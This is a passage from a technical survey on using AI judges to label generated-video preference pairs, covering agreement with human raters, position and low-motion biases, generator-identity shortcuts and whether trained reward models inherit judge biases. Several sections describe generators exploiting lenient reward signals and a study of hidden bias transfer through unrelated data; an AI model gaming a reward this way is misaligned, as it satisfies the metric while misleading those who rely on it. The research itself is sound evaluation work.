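There is also no baseline for chance agreement, though one would be easy to calculate. Random guessing among the four outcomes would score 25%, but because most of the generated clips failed their puzzles completely, a judge that always answered "both fail" could score much higher. GPT-5.5's 54% would then be less impressive.

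In WorldReasonBench, counting ties lowered GPT-5.4's agreement with human raters from 71.36% to 63.04%. Human ties can't explain the whole drop, because they make up only 9.4% of the pairs and missing all of them would lower agreement to 64.7%. The 71.36% figure probably also leaves out pairs that GPT-5.4 called ties, which raises the score of a judge that declares a tie whenever it's unsure.

### Scoring clips or comparing them

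Machine judges usually match people more often when they compare two clips directly than when they score each one separately. In WorldReasonBench, Qwen3.5-27B matched people on 73.05% of pairs by comparing and 67.63% by scoring, excluding ties. With ties counted, the difference grew to about 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash was an exception, doing slightly better by scoring (55.84% against 54.39%, with ties counted). Doubling Qwen3.5-27B's frames from about 10 to 20 didn't improve its comparisons, as agreement went from 73.05% to 72.30%.

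Separate scores are also unstable. Xu and colleagues reran six judges on the same clips with the randomness setting at zero, and between 55% and 93% of the scores changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least stable. Its scores changed by up to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since two scores within 0.05 count as a tie, a change of 0.22 can turn a tie into a win or a win into a loss.

As with VBench's metrics, a scorer can rank generators correctly and still mislabel many individual pairs. Xu and colleagues also wrote a rule-based scorer for each puzzle, which measures properties such as an object's position and color. These scorers matched just over 60% of human votes on individual pairs, yet ranked the eight generators almost exactly as people did, with rank correlations of 0.95 on one half of the puzzles and 1.00 on the other.

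### Reading a figure beside the human ceiling

A simple model shows what an agreement figure says about accuracy. Suppose two raters each pick the better clip with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

If the raters agree 70% of the time, each is right with probability a = (1 + √0.4) / 2 ≈ 0.816.

Now suppose a judge agrees with one of these raters 69.65% of the time, which is GPT-4V's figure from the VideoPrefer study. If the judge is right with probability j, then

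0.816·j + 0.184·(1 − j) = 0.6965,

which gives j = 0.81. The judge is right about as often as a person, even though it disagrees with the rater on three pairs out of ten. A perfect judge would agree with this rater only 81.6% of the time. A judge can therefore exceed the human ceiling, and it can't get close to 100% against a single rater.

The result changes if the reference is a majority vote, because a majority is right more often than one person. The table uses the same raters and judge, under the assumption that the single human rater in the third column did not take part in the majority vote.

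| Human reference | Judge that is right 81% of the time | Single human rater | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 70% | 70% | 82% |
| Majority of three | 76% | 76% | 91% |
| Majority of five | 78% | 79% | 95% |

A judge's agreement with a majority is therefore not comparable to the rate at which two individuals agree. The VideoPrefer paper may have made this comparison, because its test set had ten ratings per clip. If its reference was the average rating, then under this model the reference was nearly always right, GPT-4V was right on only about 70% of pairs, and a single human rater would have been right on 81.6%.

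The model assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which fails for real raters in two main ways. First, some pairs are harder than others. Suppose 40% of pairs are so obvious that everyone gets them right, and the other 60% are so close that everyone guesses. Two raters then agree on 40% + 30% = 70% of pairs, but each is right on only 70%. When difficulty varies, 81.6% is the highest accuracy that fits the raters' agreement, and the true figure is probably lower.

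The other problem is that raters and the judge can share preferences. If two raters and a judge all favor the stiller clip, they agree even on pairs they all get wrong. This raises both the judge's agreement and the human ceiling, so comparing the two can't reveal the shared error. Pairs labeled by construction can help, because the right answer doesn't depend on the raters' taste.

### Prompt match and visible defects

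Judges seem better at checking whether a clip shows what the prompt asked for than at noticing defects. Loupe's test has the clearest figures for video because its raters answered a separate question about each property.

| Property | Raters' votes for Loupe's clip | Gemini's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Correct appearance of the people and things requested | 89.00% | 90.00% |
| Faithfulness to the prompt | 83.33% | 87.67% |
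| Actions and order of events | 75.33% | 85.67% |
| Looks, including artifacts | 68.33% | 80.33% |

Gemini agreed with people about 7 points less often on looks than on faithfulness to the prompt. But the properties rank in the same order by Gemini's agreement as by raters' preference for Loupe's clips, so some of the difference probably arises because the clips were closer in quality on looks. People also agree with each other less about looks. In WorldReasonBench, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for reasoning and 0.65 for both looks and consistency over time. A fair comparison would need to account for how often people agree with each other on each property, which Zeng and colleagues don't report.

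Judges can miss defects. In one of VBVR-Pro's color-mixing puzzles, the generated ball had the wrong hue, but three judges gave the clip at least 0.80, while the rule-based scorer gave it 0.40. In another puzzle, the generator changed the sizes and colors of circles that should have stayed the same, and one judge gave the clip 0.93. Judges can also be too harsh, and a correct answer to a pattern puzzle got scores as low as 0.24.

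This leniency can affect a generator trained on a judge's scores. When Xu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B as the reward, the generator's white backgrounds turned gray after about 400 training steps and stayed gray until about step 600. The objects still moved correctly, and the judge apparently didn't penalize the gray reliably.

Cao and colleagues excluded LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-8B from their study because neither reported a physics error in any clip. Among the 16 judges they kept, severity was almost unrelated to accuracy. The half that gave higher error scores had nearly the same average correlation with human raters as the half that gave lower ones. (The paper calls the judges that assign more error "lenient", the reverse of the usual meaning.) Covering many physical concepts didn't guarantee accuracy either. Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.6V, both in their reasoning modes, each covered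 18 concepts, but their correlations with human raters were 0.484 and 0.163.

The evidence from still images is similar but less specific. Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *ImagenWorld*, had three people rate each image on prompt match, looks, coherence and artifacts, and mark the objects or regions that were wrong. The best automatic scores ordered up to 79% of pairs as people did, which is close to or above the rate of agreement between people. The team still concludes that automatic judges are worse than people at identifying particular flaws. A judge can rank two images correctly because one is obviously better, without finding specific flaws such as an extra finger in either image.

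The advantage on prompt match has exceptions. On WorldReward's benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people more often on appearance than on whether the camera followed its commands. In WorldReasonBench, GPT-5.4's agreement with people was lowest, at 63.68%, on prompts that depend on exact text or data, compared with 67.84% to 78.43% on the other three kinds. The advantage probably applies mainly to things a judge can confirm in one frame, such as whether a requested object is present. It is weaker when a match depends on movement or small details.

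### A check to run before labeling at scale

A developer can test a judge with about 300 human-labeled pairs before paying for thousands of machine labels. The clips should come from the same generators and prompts as the pairs the judge will label, since results on old or unusually varied clips may not carry over.

Two people first score each clip from 1 to 5. The developer uses their average scores to choose 100 pairs with a gap of 0.5 or less, 100 with a gap between 0.5 and 1.5, and 100 with a wider gap. Three other people then compare the clips in each pair, with ties allowed. Using different people for the two steps keeps one rater's mistake from affecting both the gap and the reference label.

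The judge then labels the same 300 pairs with the prompt and settings planned for the full dataset. The most useful results to report are:

- The judge's average agreement with a single rater at each gap size, beside the raters' average agreement with one another on the same pairs. Both figures should follow the same rule for ties, and the report should give the number of ties and say whether people or the judge declared them.
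- The agreement that a simple rule would reach, such as always choosing the stronger generator's clip.
- The share of labels that change when the clips swap places, and the share that change when the same query runs twice.
- How often the judge picks the clip with less motion, and how often people do. A large difference is a sign of systematic error.
- Separate figures for prompt match, motion and visible defects, if the judge will label all three.

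An overall agreement figure should weight each gap size by its share of the real dataset. Suppose a judge agrees with raters on 90% of wide-gap pairs, 70% of medium pairs and 50% of close ones, and averages 70% on the 300 test pairs. If only 20% of the real pairs are wide, 40% are medium and 40% are close, the expected agreement is 0.2 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 66%.

With 100 pairs at each gap size, an agreement of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a judge that guesses on close pairs, but not to choose between two judges whose agreement rates differ by a few points. Using 300 pairs at each gap size would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

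The results suggest that developers should pay people to label close pairs, or leave them out, when people agree with one another but the judge doesn't match them. They also suggest treating close pairs as ties when people disagree with one another.

The check takes 900 comparisons and at most 1,200 scores for one question. That is about a thousandth of the 1.6 million judgments behind VideoReward's dataset, so a developer can repeat it whenever the judge or the generators change.

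## Which biases pass into the trained reward model

A reward model will probably learn the biases of the judge that labeled its training data, because it reproduces the proportions in its labels and systematic errors don't average out. For example, if the judge picks the stiller clip more often than human raters do, the reward model probably will too. For video, this is mostly an inference. Some studies measure a bias in judges and others measure it in reward models, but none seems to have tested a judge and the reward model trained on its labels for the same bias. Several of the best-documented biases also appear in reward models trained on human labels, so machine judges can't be the only source.

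### Recognizing the generator

When the clips in a pair come from different generators, the label depends heavily on which generator is better overall. Li and colleagues, who built IsoVRM, measured this dependence in three sets of human preferences. Their predictor is given only the names of the two generators and picks the one that won more often against the other in the rest of the data. The table shows how often its picks matched people's preferences, excluding ties.

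| Benchmark | Generators | Names alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 (2,494 pairs) | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

Only the two UnifiedReward models beat the names, and only on the first two benchmarks.

A strong generator usually makes the better clip, so a reward model can often predict preferences from which generator made each clip. A model that learns this generator-identity shortcut instead of judging the clips may misjudge clips from a generator it has never seen. It is also less useful for training a generator, because all the clips it has to compare then come from the same source.

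VideoReward shows signs of the first problem. The next table gives the share of comparisons each VBench-2.0 generator wins according to people and to two reward models.

| Generator | In VideoReward's training data | People | VideoReward | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | yes, in other versions | 64.6% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| Sora | no | 61.9% | 47.9% | 70.2% |
| HunyuanVideo | no | 47.6% | 41.1% | 42.9% |
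| CogVideo | yes | 28.1% | 40.9% | 9.7% |

VideoReward overrates the two generators it was trained on and underrates the two it wasn't, including Sora by 14.0 points. The win rate it gives CogVideo is close to CogVideo's 44.8% on VideoGen-RewardBench, so it may have learned an old ranking. But with only four generators, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

VideoReward was trained on human labels, but the same shortcut is available when a machine labels pairs of clips from different generators. Suppose generator X's clips beat generator Y's in 75% of pairs. A Bradley–Terry model that scores every X clip 1.10 above every Y clip lowers its average loss from 0.69 to 0.56 without judging any individual clip.

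Judges may strengthen the shortcut, because they notice differences between generators more reliably than faults in individual clips. GPT-4.1 preferred the stronger generator's clip in 85.5% of IsoVRBench's pairs with a 5-billion-parameter generator, but did far worse when only the timing differed. Its labels would therefore keep most of the information about the generator and lose much of the rest. No one has measured this effect in a student trained on machine labels. The closest evidence is that WorldReward's student lost most of its lead over GPT-5.5 on a test that included an unfamiliar generator, but that drop has other possible explanations.

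The usual remedy is to make both clips with the same generator, as VideoDPO does for all its pairs and IsoVRM does for five of its eight kinds. Adding IsoVRM's pairs to VideoReward's human-labeled training data raised accuracy on VBench-2.0 by 7.2 points. The resulting model, IsoVRM-VR, ranks the four generators in the same order as people do, but its win rates differ from the human ones by 12.0 points on average, compared with 9.9 for VideoReward. It overstates how often the best generator wins and the worst loses. The model may still be scoring clips partly by their generator, since three of the eight kinds of pair compare generators, or it may just be more consistent than people are.

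A developer can check for the problem before training by testing the names-only predictor against the judge's labels and against human labels for the same pairs. If it predicts the judge's labels much better than the human ones, the judge may be responding to each generator's general look.

### Frame order

IsoVRBench's shuffled clips contain the same frames as the originals, so the order of events is the only way to tell which clip is better. People chose the original every time. The table compares results on shuffled clips with results on clips with held frames, which make the motion stutter, and on clips from a weaker generator. Ties count as errors.

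| Labeler or reward model | Shuffled segments | Held frames | Weaker generator (5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 93% | 98% |
| VideoReward | 60.8% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 58.9% | 64.7% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (judge) | 57.1% | 60.8% | 82.6% |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 52.6% | 54.3% | 86.7% |
| VisionReward | 27.7% | 31.7% | 86.3% |

VideoReward was the most accurate of the nine reward models on shuffled clips, and six of the nine were at or below chance. VisionReward's low score comes largely from ties. When it had a preference, it picked the original 47.4% of the time. Accuracy on five published benchmarks didn't predict accuracy on shuffled clips. The rank correlations across the nine models ranged from −0.15 to 0.37, and none was statistically significant.

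Showing a model more frames helps it detect repeated frames but, on average, barely helps it detect shuffled ones. Li and colleagues tested all eleven models with 4 to 48 frames per clip. Going from four frames to the most that each model accepts raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points on repeated frames and 1.5 points on shuffled ones. On shuffled clips, VideoReward gained 16.9 points to reach 66.1%, the best result of any model, while GPT-4.1 lost 6.6 points and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.1. More frames probably help more with repetition because repeated frames are next to each other and easy to spot in a dense sample, whereas detecting a shuffle requires relating frames that are far apart.

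A student trained on GPT-4.1's labels would probably learn almost nothing about the order of events, because GPT-4.1 barely detects it. If GPT-4.1's errors were random, a student trained on enough of its labels for shuffled pairs would learn to prefer the original by a score gap of 0.36 (the logarithm of 0.589/0.411). But GPT-4.1 may be reacting to the sudden cuts that shuffling creates, and in ordinary pairs a wrong order of events comes mixed with many other differences. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and scored each clip separately from eight frames. Newer judges that compare two clips directly may do better, and anyone planning to use one as a teacher could test it on a few hundred shuffled pairs.

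The results from human-labeled models make it less likely that the machine labeler is to blame. People can easily see the correct order, yet VideoReward, trained on 182,000 human comparisons, still gets only 60.8%. Ordinary preference pairs probably contain too few cases in which order decides the winner, so even perfect labels would teach a model little about it. Fixing this takes different pairs as well as better labels. The IsoVRM models, trained on constructed pairs, got 85 to 90% of new shuffled clips right.

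### Which clip comes first

The order in which a judge sees two clips often affects its answer. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) had language-model judges compare human and AI edits of the same video. Being shown first added 17.7 percentage points to a video's chances of being preferred, more than the 12.1 points that AI edits gained from their content. Repeated runs in the same order agreed closely, so repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't expose the bias.

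Position bias also occurs in trained reward models. *AesRM* (2026) ran pairs through reward models in both orders and counted how often the preferred video changed. AesRM's own models, which compare two videos in one input, changed their preference on under 20% of pairs, and on only about 10% of those in GenAI-Bench. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that reward models that score each item separately have no position bias by design.

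A reward model that scores clips separately can still inherit position bias from the judge that labeled its training data. Suppose the judge picks the first of two equally good clips 65% of the time. If the developer shuffles the order of each pair, the two clips win equally often and the bias only adds noise. But if generator X's clips always come first, 65% of the labels favor X, and a Bradley–Terry model learns to score X's clips 0.62 higher. Inspecting the trained model would not reveal that this preference came from clip order.

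Larger judges may be less affected, but the evidence is mixed. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, had judges choose one of three or four images for each of 300 prompts about particular cultures, then repeated each choice with the images in different positions. A judge with 4 billion parameters picked the first image in 48.8% of calls, against 27.8% expected by chance, and changed its choice on 59.7% of prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B, picked the first image in 27.3% of calls but still changed its choice on 43.0% of prompts. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on pairs of images and found severe position bias at every model size. With the images swapped, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people only 49.9% of the time.

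Even strong proprietary judges are affected by the order of the images. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turned comparison figures from computer vision papers into 309 multiple-choice questions, such as which image has the sharpest edges. The correct answer was the result described as best in the original paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate of 21 judges, chose the same image in every order on only 64.7% of questions.

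The standard remedy for order bias is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and treat conflicting answers as a tie, as DenseDPO does. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does the same but doesn't let the judge itself answer "tie". On pairs, apparently of edited images, where people preferred one side, an 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with them 83.9% of the time when it had to choose and 54.9% when it could also declare a tie.

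That 29-point gap overstates the downside of allowing ties when labeling, because the 54.9% accuracy counts every tie as an error. The judge called a tie on nearly 40% of these pairs. When it did pick a side, it was right about 89% of the time, according to the published breakdown. For every 100 such pairs, forced choice gives 84 correct labels and 16 wrong ones, while allowing ties gives about 55 correct and 6 or 7 wrong. Forced choice is better for ranking generators, but a smaller number of cleaner labels might be just as good for a training set.

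Checking a judge's choices across orders works only when order is the judge's actual weakness. In Seo's tests, the small judge's choices were good when all three orders agreed, and worse than random on the other prompts. The same filter threw out mostly good choices from the larger judge. On the 59 prompts where the small judge agreed with a second, weaker judge, its choices were worse than random, probably because both preferred images near the start. Any pipeline that uses one judge to check another, as WorldReward does, has this weakness if the two share a bias.

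Training can also reduce position bias. Vu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on 2,687 questions, showing the options of each question in every rotated order. Accuracy on questions from unseen papers rose from 50.4% to 61.0%. The judge chose the last option 43.9% of the time, down from 50.7%, while that option was correct 38.8% of the time. Without the reordered copies, accuracy rose by only 2.0 points and the preference for the last option remained. The training answers came from the papers' authors, who have no position bias of this kind, so a model trained on a biased judge's labels might improve less.

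Position bias is well documented in judges and in some reward models. None of these studies compares a biased teacher with its student, so the claim that the bias passes from one to the other is an inference.

### Judging without looking

Some judges barely use the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had judges choose the better of two written answers to a question about an image. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.45% to 65.46% on one benchmark and from 61.12% to 57.92% on another. The other five models also lost less than 5 percentage points.

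The judges picked the more informative answer, meaning the one with more detail and explanation, instead of checking the answers against the image. Zou and colleagues measured this by subtracting a judge's accuracy on questions where the more informative answer was wrong from its accuracy where that answer was right. The gap was over 30 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and over 50 for the other judges. The judges frequently gave the correct answer when asked the question directly, then picked the wrong one when judging. Answer length explains only part of the gap, which for GPT-4o fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points when the two answers were equally long.

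The proposed remedy, BIRCH, has the judge first rewrite the candidate answers to fit the image, then compare the originals with this corrected version. BIRCH reduced the bias by up to 17% and raised accuracy by up to 9.8%.

This result applies only partly to video preference pairs, where a judge compares clips rather than written answers. Vu and colleagues tested judges on a closer task, choosing among images. When they replaced the images with blank tiles, the accuracy of all six judges fell to roughly chance, so the judges had been relying on the images. But when they removed the criterion and asked only which output was better overall, the judges kept 86 to 97% of their accuracy. A judge asked to label motion may therefore give much the same answer as one asked about overall quality, and a reward model trained on those labels would then learn a motion score that largely duplicates its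 general score.

Informativeness could also affect video labels if judges prefer clips that show more objects or events than the prompt requests, as they prefer longer answers. This would fit WorldReasonBench's finding that a judge overrated longer Sora 2 clips. No one has tested whether judges have this preference or whether a student inherits it. An easy test of a judge's motion labels is to give it a single frame from each clip. If most of the labels stay the same, they aren't based on motion.

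### Low motion

In the reward model behind *McSc*, a project of Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, low motion correlated with high scores for other qualities. The correlation may be accurate, since generated clips with more motion often look worse. It becomes a problem when a generator can raise its score by producing clips with less motion.

*McSc* corrects for this when it trains the generator by DPO. It gives the pull toward the winning clip and the push away from the losing one separate weights:

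w_W = 0.5 + σ(Δ_object + Δ_camera), w_L = 2 − w_W.

Here Δ_object is the winner's score for object motion minus the loser's, and Δ_camera is the same difference for camera motion. If both clips move equally, both weights are 1. If the winner's motion scores total 2 points less than the loser's, the weight favoring the winner drops to 0.62.

But the formula then raises the weight that pushes the generator away from the losing video, the one with more motion, to 1.38. This seems to work against the correction's purpose. The two weights always add up to 2, so a pair whose winner has little motion doesn't count for less overall. The formula doesn't make clear why the correction should preserve motion, but the published results on the generator VideoCrafter2 are good.

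| Training | Dynamic degree | VBench total |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 42.50 | 80.44 |
| Imitating the winning clips only | 40.06 | 78.47 |
| VideoDPO, metric labels | 32.64 | 81.93 |
| *McSc*, correcting for camera motion only | 38.65 | 82.81 |
| *McSc*, correcting for object motion only | 40.57 | 83.15 |
| *McSc*, correcting for both | 43.26 | 83.97 |

The full method kept all of the original motion and had the highest total. However, it differs from VideoDPO in its labels as well as its weights, because *McSc* relabeled VideoDPO's clips with its own reward model. The table has no run that combines the new labels with ordinary DPO, so some of the recovered motion may come from better labels. The clearest sign that the weights themselves help is the effect of correcting for both kinds of motion rather than only one.

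Whether machine labels make the bias against motion worse than human labels do depends on the labeler. VideoDPO's metric-based labels reduced motion in VideoCrafter2 but increased it in CogVideo. For model judges, the closest comparison is in DenseDPO's experiments with matched clips. On the same test prompts, training on human whole-clip labels left the generator's motion unchanged, while training on GPT-o3's whole-clip labels lowered it by about 9%. This suggests that GPT-o3 was more biased than the human annotators, but the two results use different measures of motion and different numbers of pairs. On another set of prompts, training on the human labels also reduced motion.

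A reward model can be biased toward still video. VisionReward, which was trained on human labels, usually preferred frozen copies of videos to the originals. Nobody has run this test on both GPT-o3 and a reward model trained on its labels.

### How training can magnify a bias

A small bias in the labels can grow when a generator trains against the reward model. Lian and colleagues trace this to the Bradley–Terry loss, which widens the gap between winners and losers but doesn't limit the gaps among winners. The model can therefore score a few winning clips much higher than others because of some irrelevant feature, and the generator soon learns to produce more of that feature.

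Their remedy is to include tied pairs of two good clips, for which the loss is

−½ ln σ(r_A − r_B) − ½ ln σ(r_B − r_A),

which is smallest when the two scores are equal. Two good clips that score 2 points apart have a loss of 1.13, compared with 0.69 for equal scores, so training pulls them together.

Adding the tied pairs barely changed how often the reward model agreed with people (77.63% without them and 78.27% with them), but it clearly improved the generator's automatic scores. VBench-2.0's score for human figures rose from 0.843 to 0.869 without the tied pairs and to 0.900 with them. VideoReward's motion score rose from −0.10 to 0.17 without them and to 0.33 with them. The labels came from people, but a developer with machine labels could use the same idea against a known shortcut, for example by adding tied pairs of a lively clip and a calm one that are both free of faults.

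### Testing inheritance directly

For video, researchers tend to assert the inheritance of bias without measuring it. *RationalRewards* (2026) trained a reward model for generated images on explanations written by Qwen3-VL-32B. It warns that the student inherits the teacher's blind spots, such as fine details of physics, but acknowledges that it did not include a comprehensive audit of bias. For RoboAlign-R1, Wu and colleagues report that their small student's scores correlate highly with the teacher's. That was their goal, but it also means that the student probably copies many of the teacher's mistakes. WorldReward's student almost exactly matched Gemini's average accuracy when it trained only on Gemini's labels, but the team didn't report whether the two were wrong on the same pairs.

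More direct evidence comes from outside video. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained language models to answer factual questions, with another language model judging the answers. These student models took on the judge's blind spots but gained little of its knowledge. Training mostly taught them when not to answer. Students trained with Claude Sonnet as the judge scored on average only 0.3 points above an untrained student that said "I don't know" equally often.

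The best design for a controlled test comes from Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*. They trained one copy of a vision-language model to prefer pictures of a certain animal and trained a control copy on the same pictures with balanced labels. Both copies then did an unrelated task, counting shapes and writing numbers within a range set by the count. Next, they trained two fresh copies of the original model, one on the biased copy's numbers and one on the control copy's. The model trained on the biased copy's numbers chose the favored animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than the other, although its training data contained no animals.

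This hidden route works best when the teacher and student start from the same base model, so it probably matters little for an open student that learns from GPT or Gemini labels. It may matter when a developer uses a large open model to label data for a smaller one of the same family. Preference labels also pass on bias much more directly, because they record the teacher's bias on the task that the student learns.

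A student can also get a bias from its own base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found this in text reward models, whose biases varied with the language model they were built on. Finding the same bias in a teacher and a student therefore doesn't prove that the labels transferred it.

An experiment that separates these causes would need three students built on the same base model and trained on the same pairs of clips:

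- One learns from the judge's labels.
- One learns from human labels.
- One learns from human labels with enough of them flipped at random to match the judge's rate of disagreement with people.

The third student's results show how much wrong labels hurt in general, so any further difference in the first student must come from the judge's particular mistakes. The base model's own biases affect all three students.

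The experiment would then test the judge, a group of people and the three students on the same pairs, in which the better clip is known in advance. Some pairs could match a clip with a frozen copy to test for a bias toward low motion, and others could match it with a shuffled copy to test sensitivity to frame order. To test for the generator-identity shortcut, the experiment would use human-labeled clips from generators absent from the training pairs.

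Suppose people choose the frozen copy 5% of the time and the judge chooses it 45% of the time. If a student trained on the judge's labels chooses it 35% of the time and one trained on randomly flipped labels chooses it 15% of the time, the first student has inherited (35 − 15) / (45 − 5) = half of the judge's excess bias. With 1,000 test pairs, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about 3 points. Training each student several times with different random seeds would show how much of the difference between the two students is due to chance.

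The DenseDPO team collected human and GPT-o3 labels for the same 30,000 pairs to measure how often they agreed, so it may already have the most expensive part of this experiment. It would mainly need to train the reward models and build the test clips.
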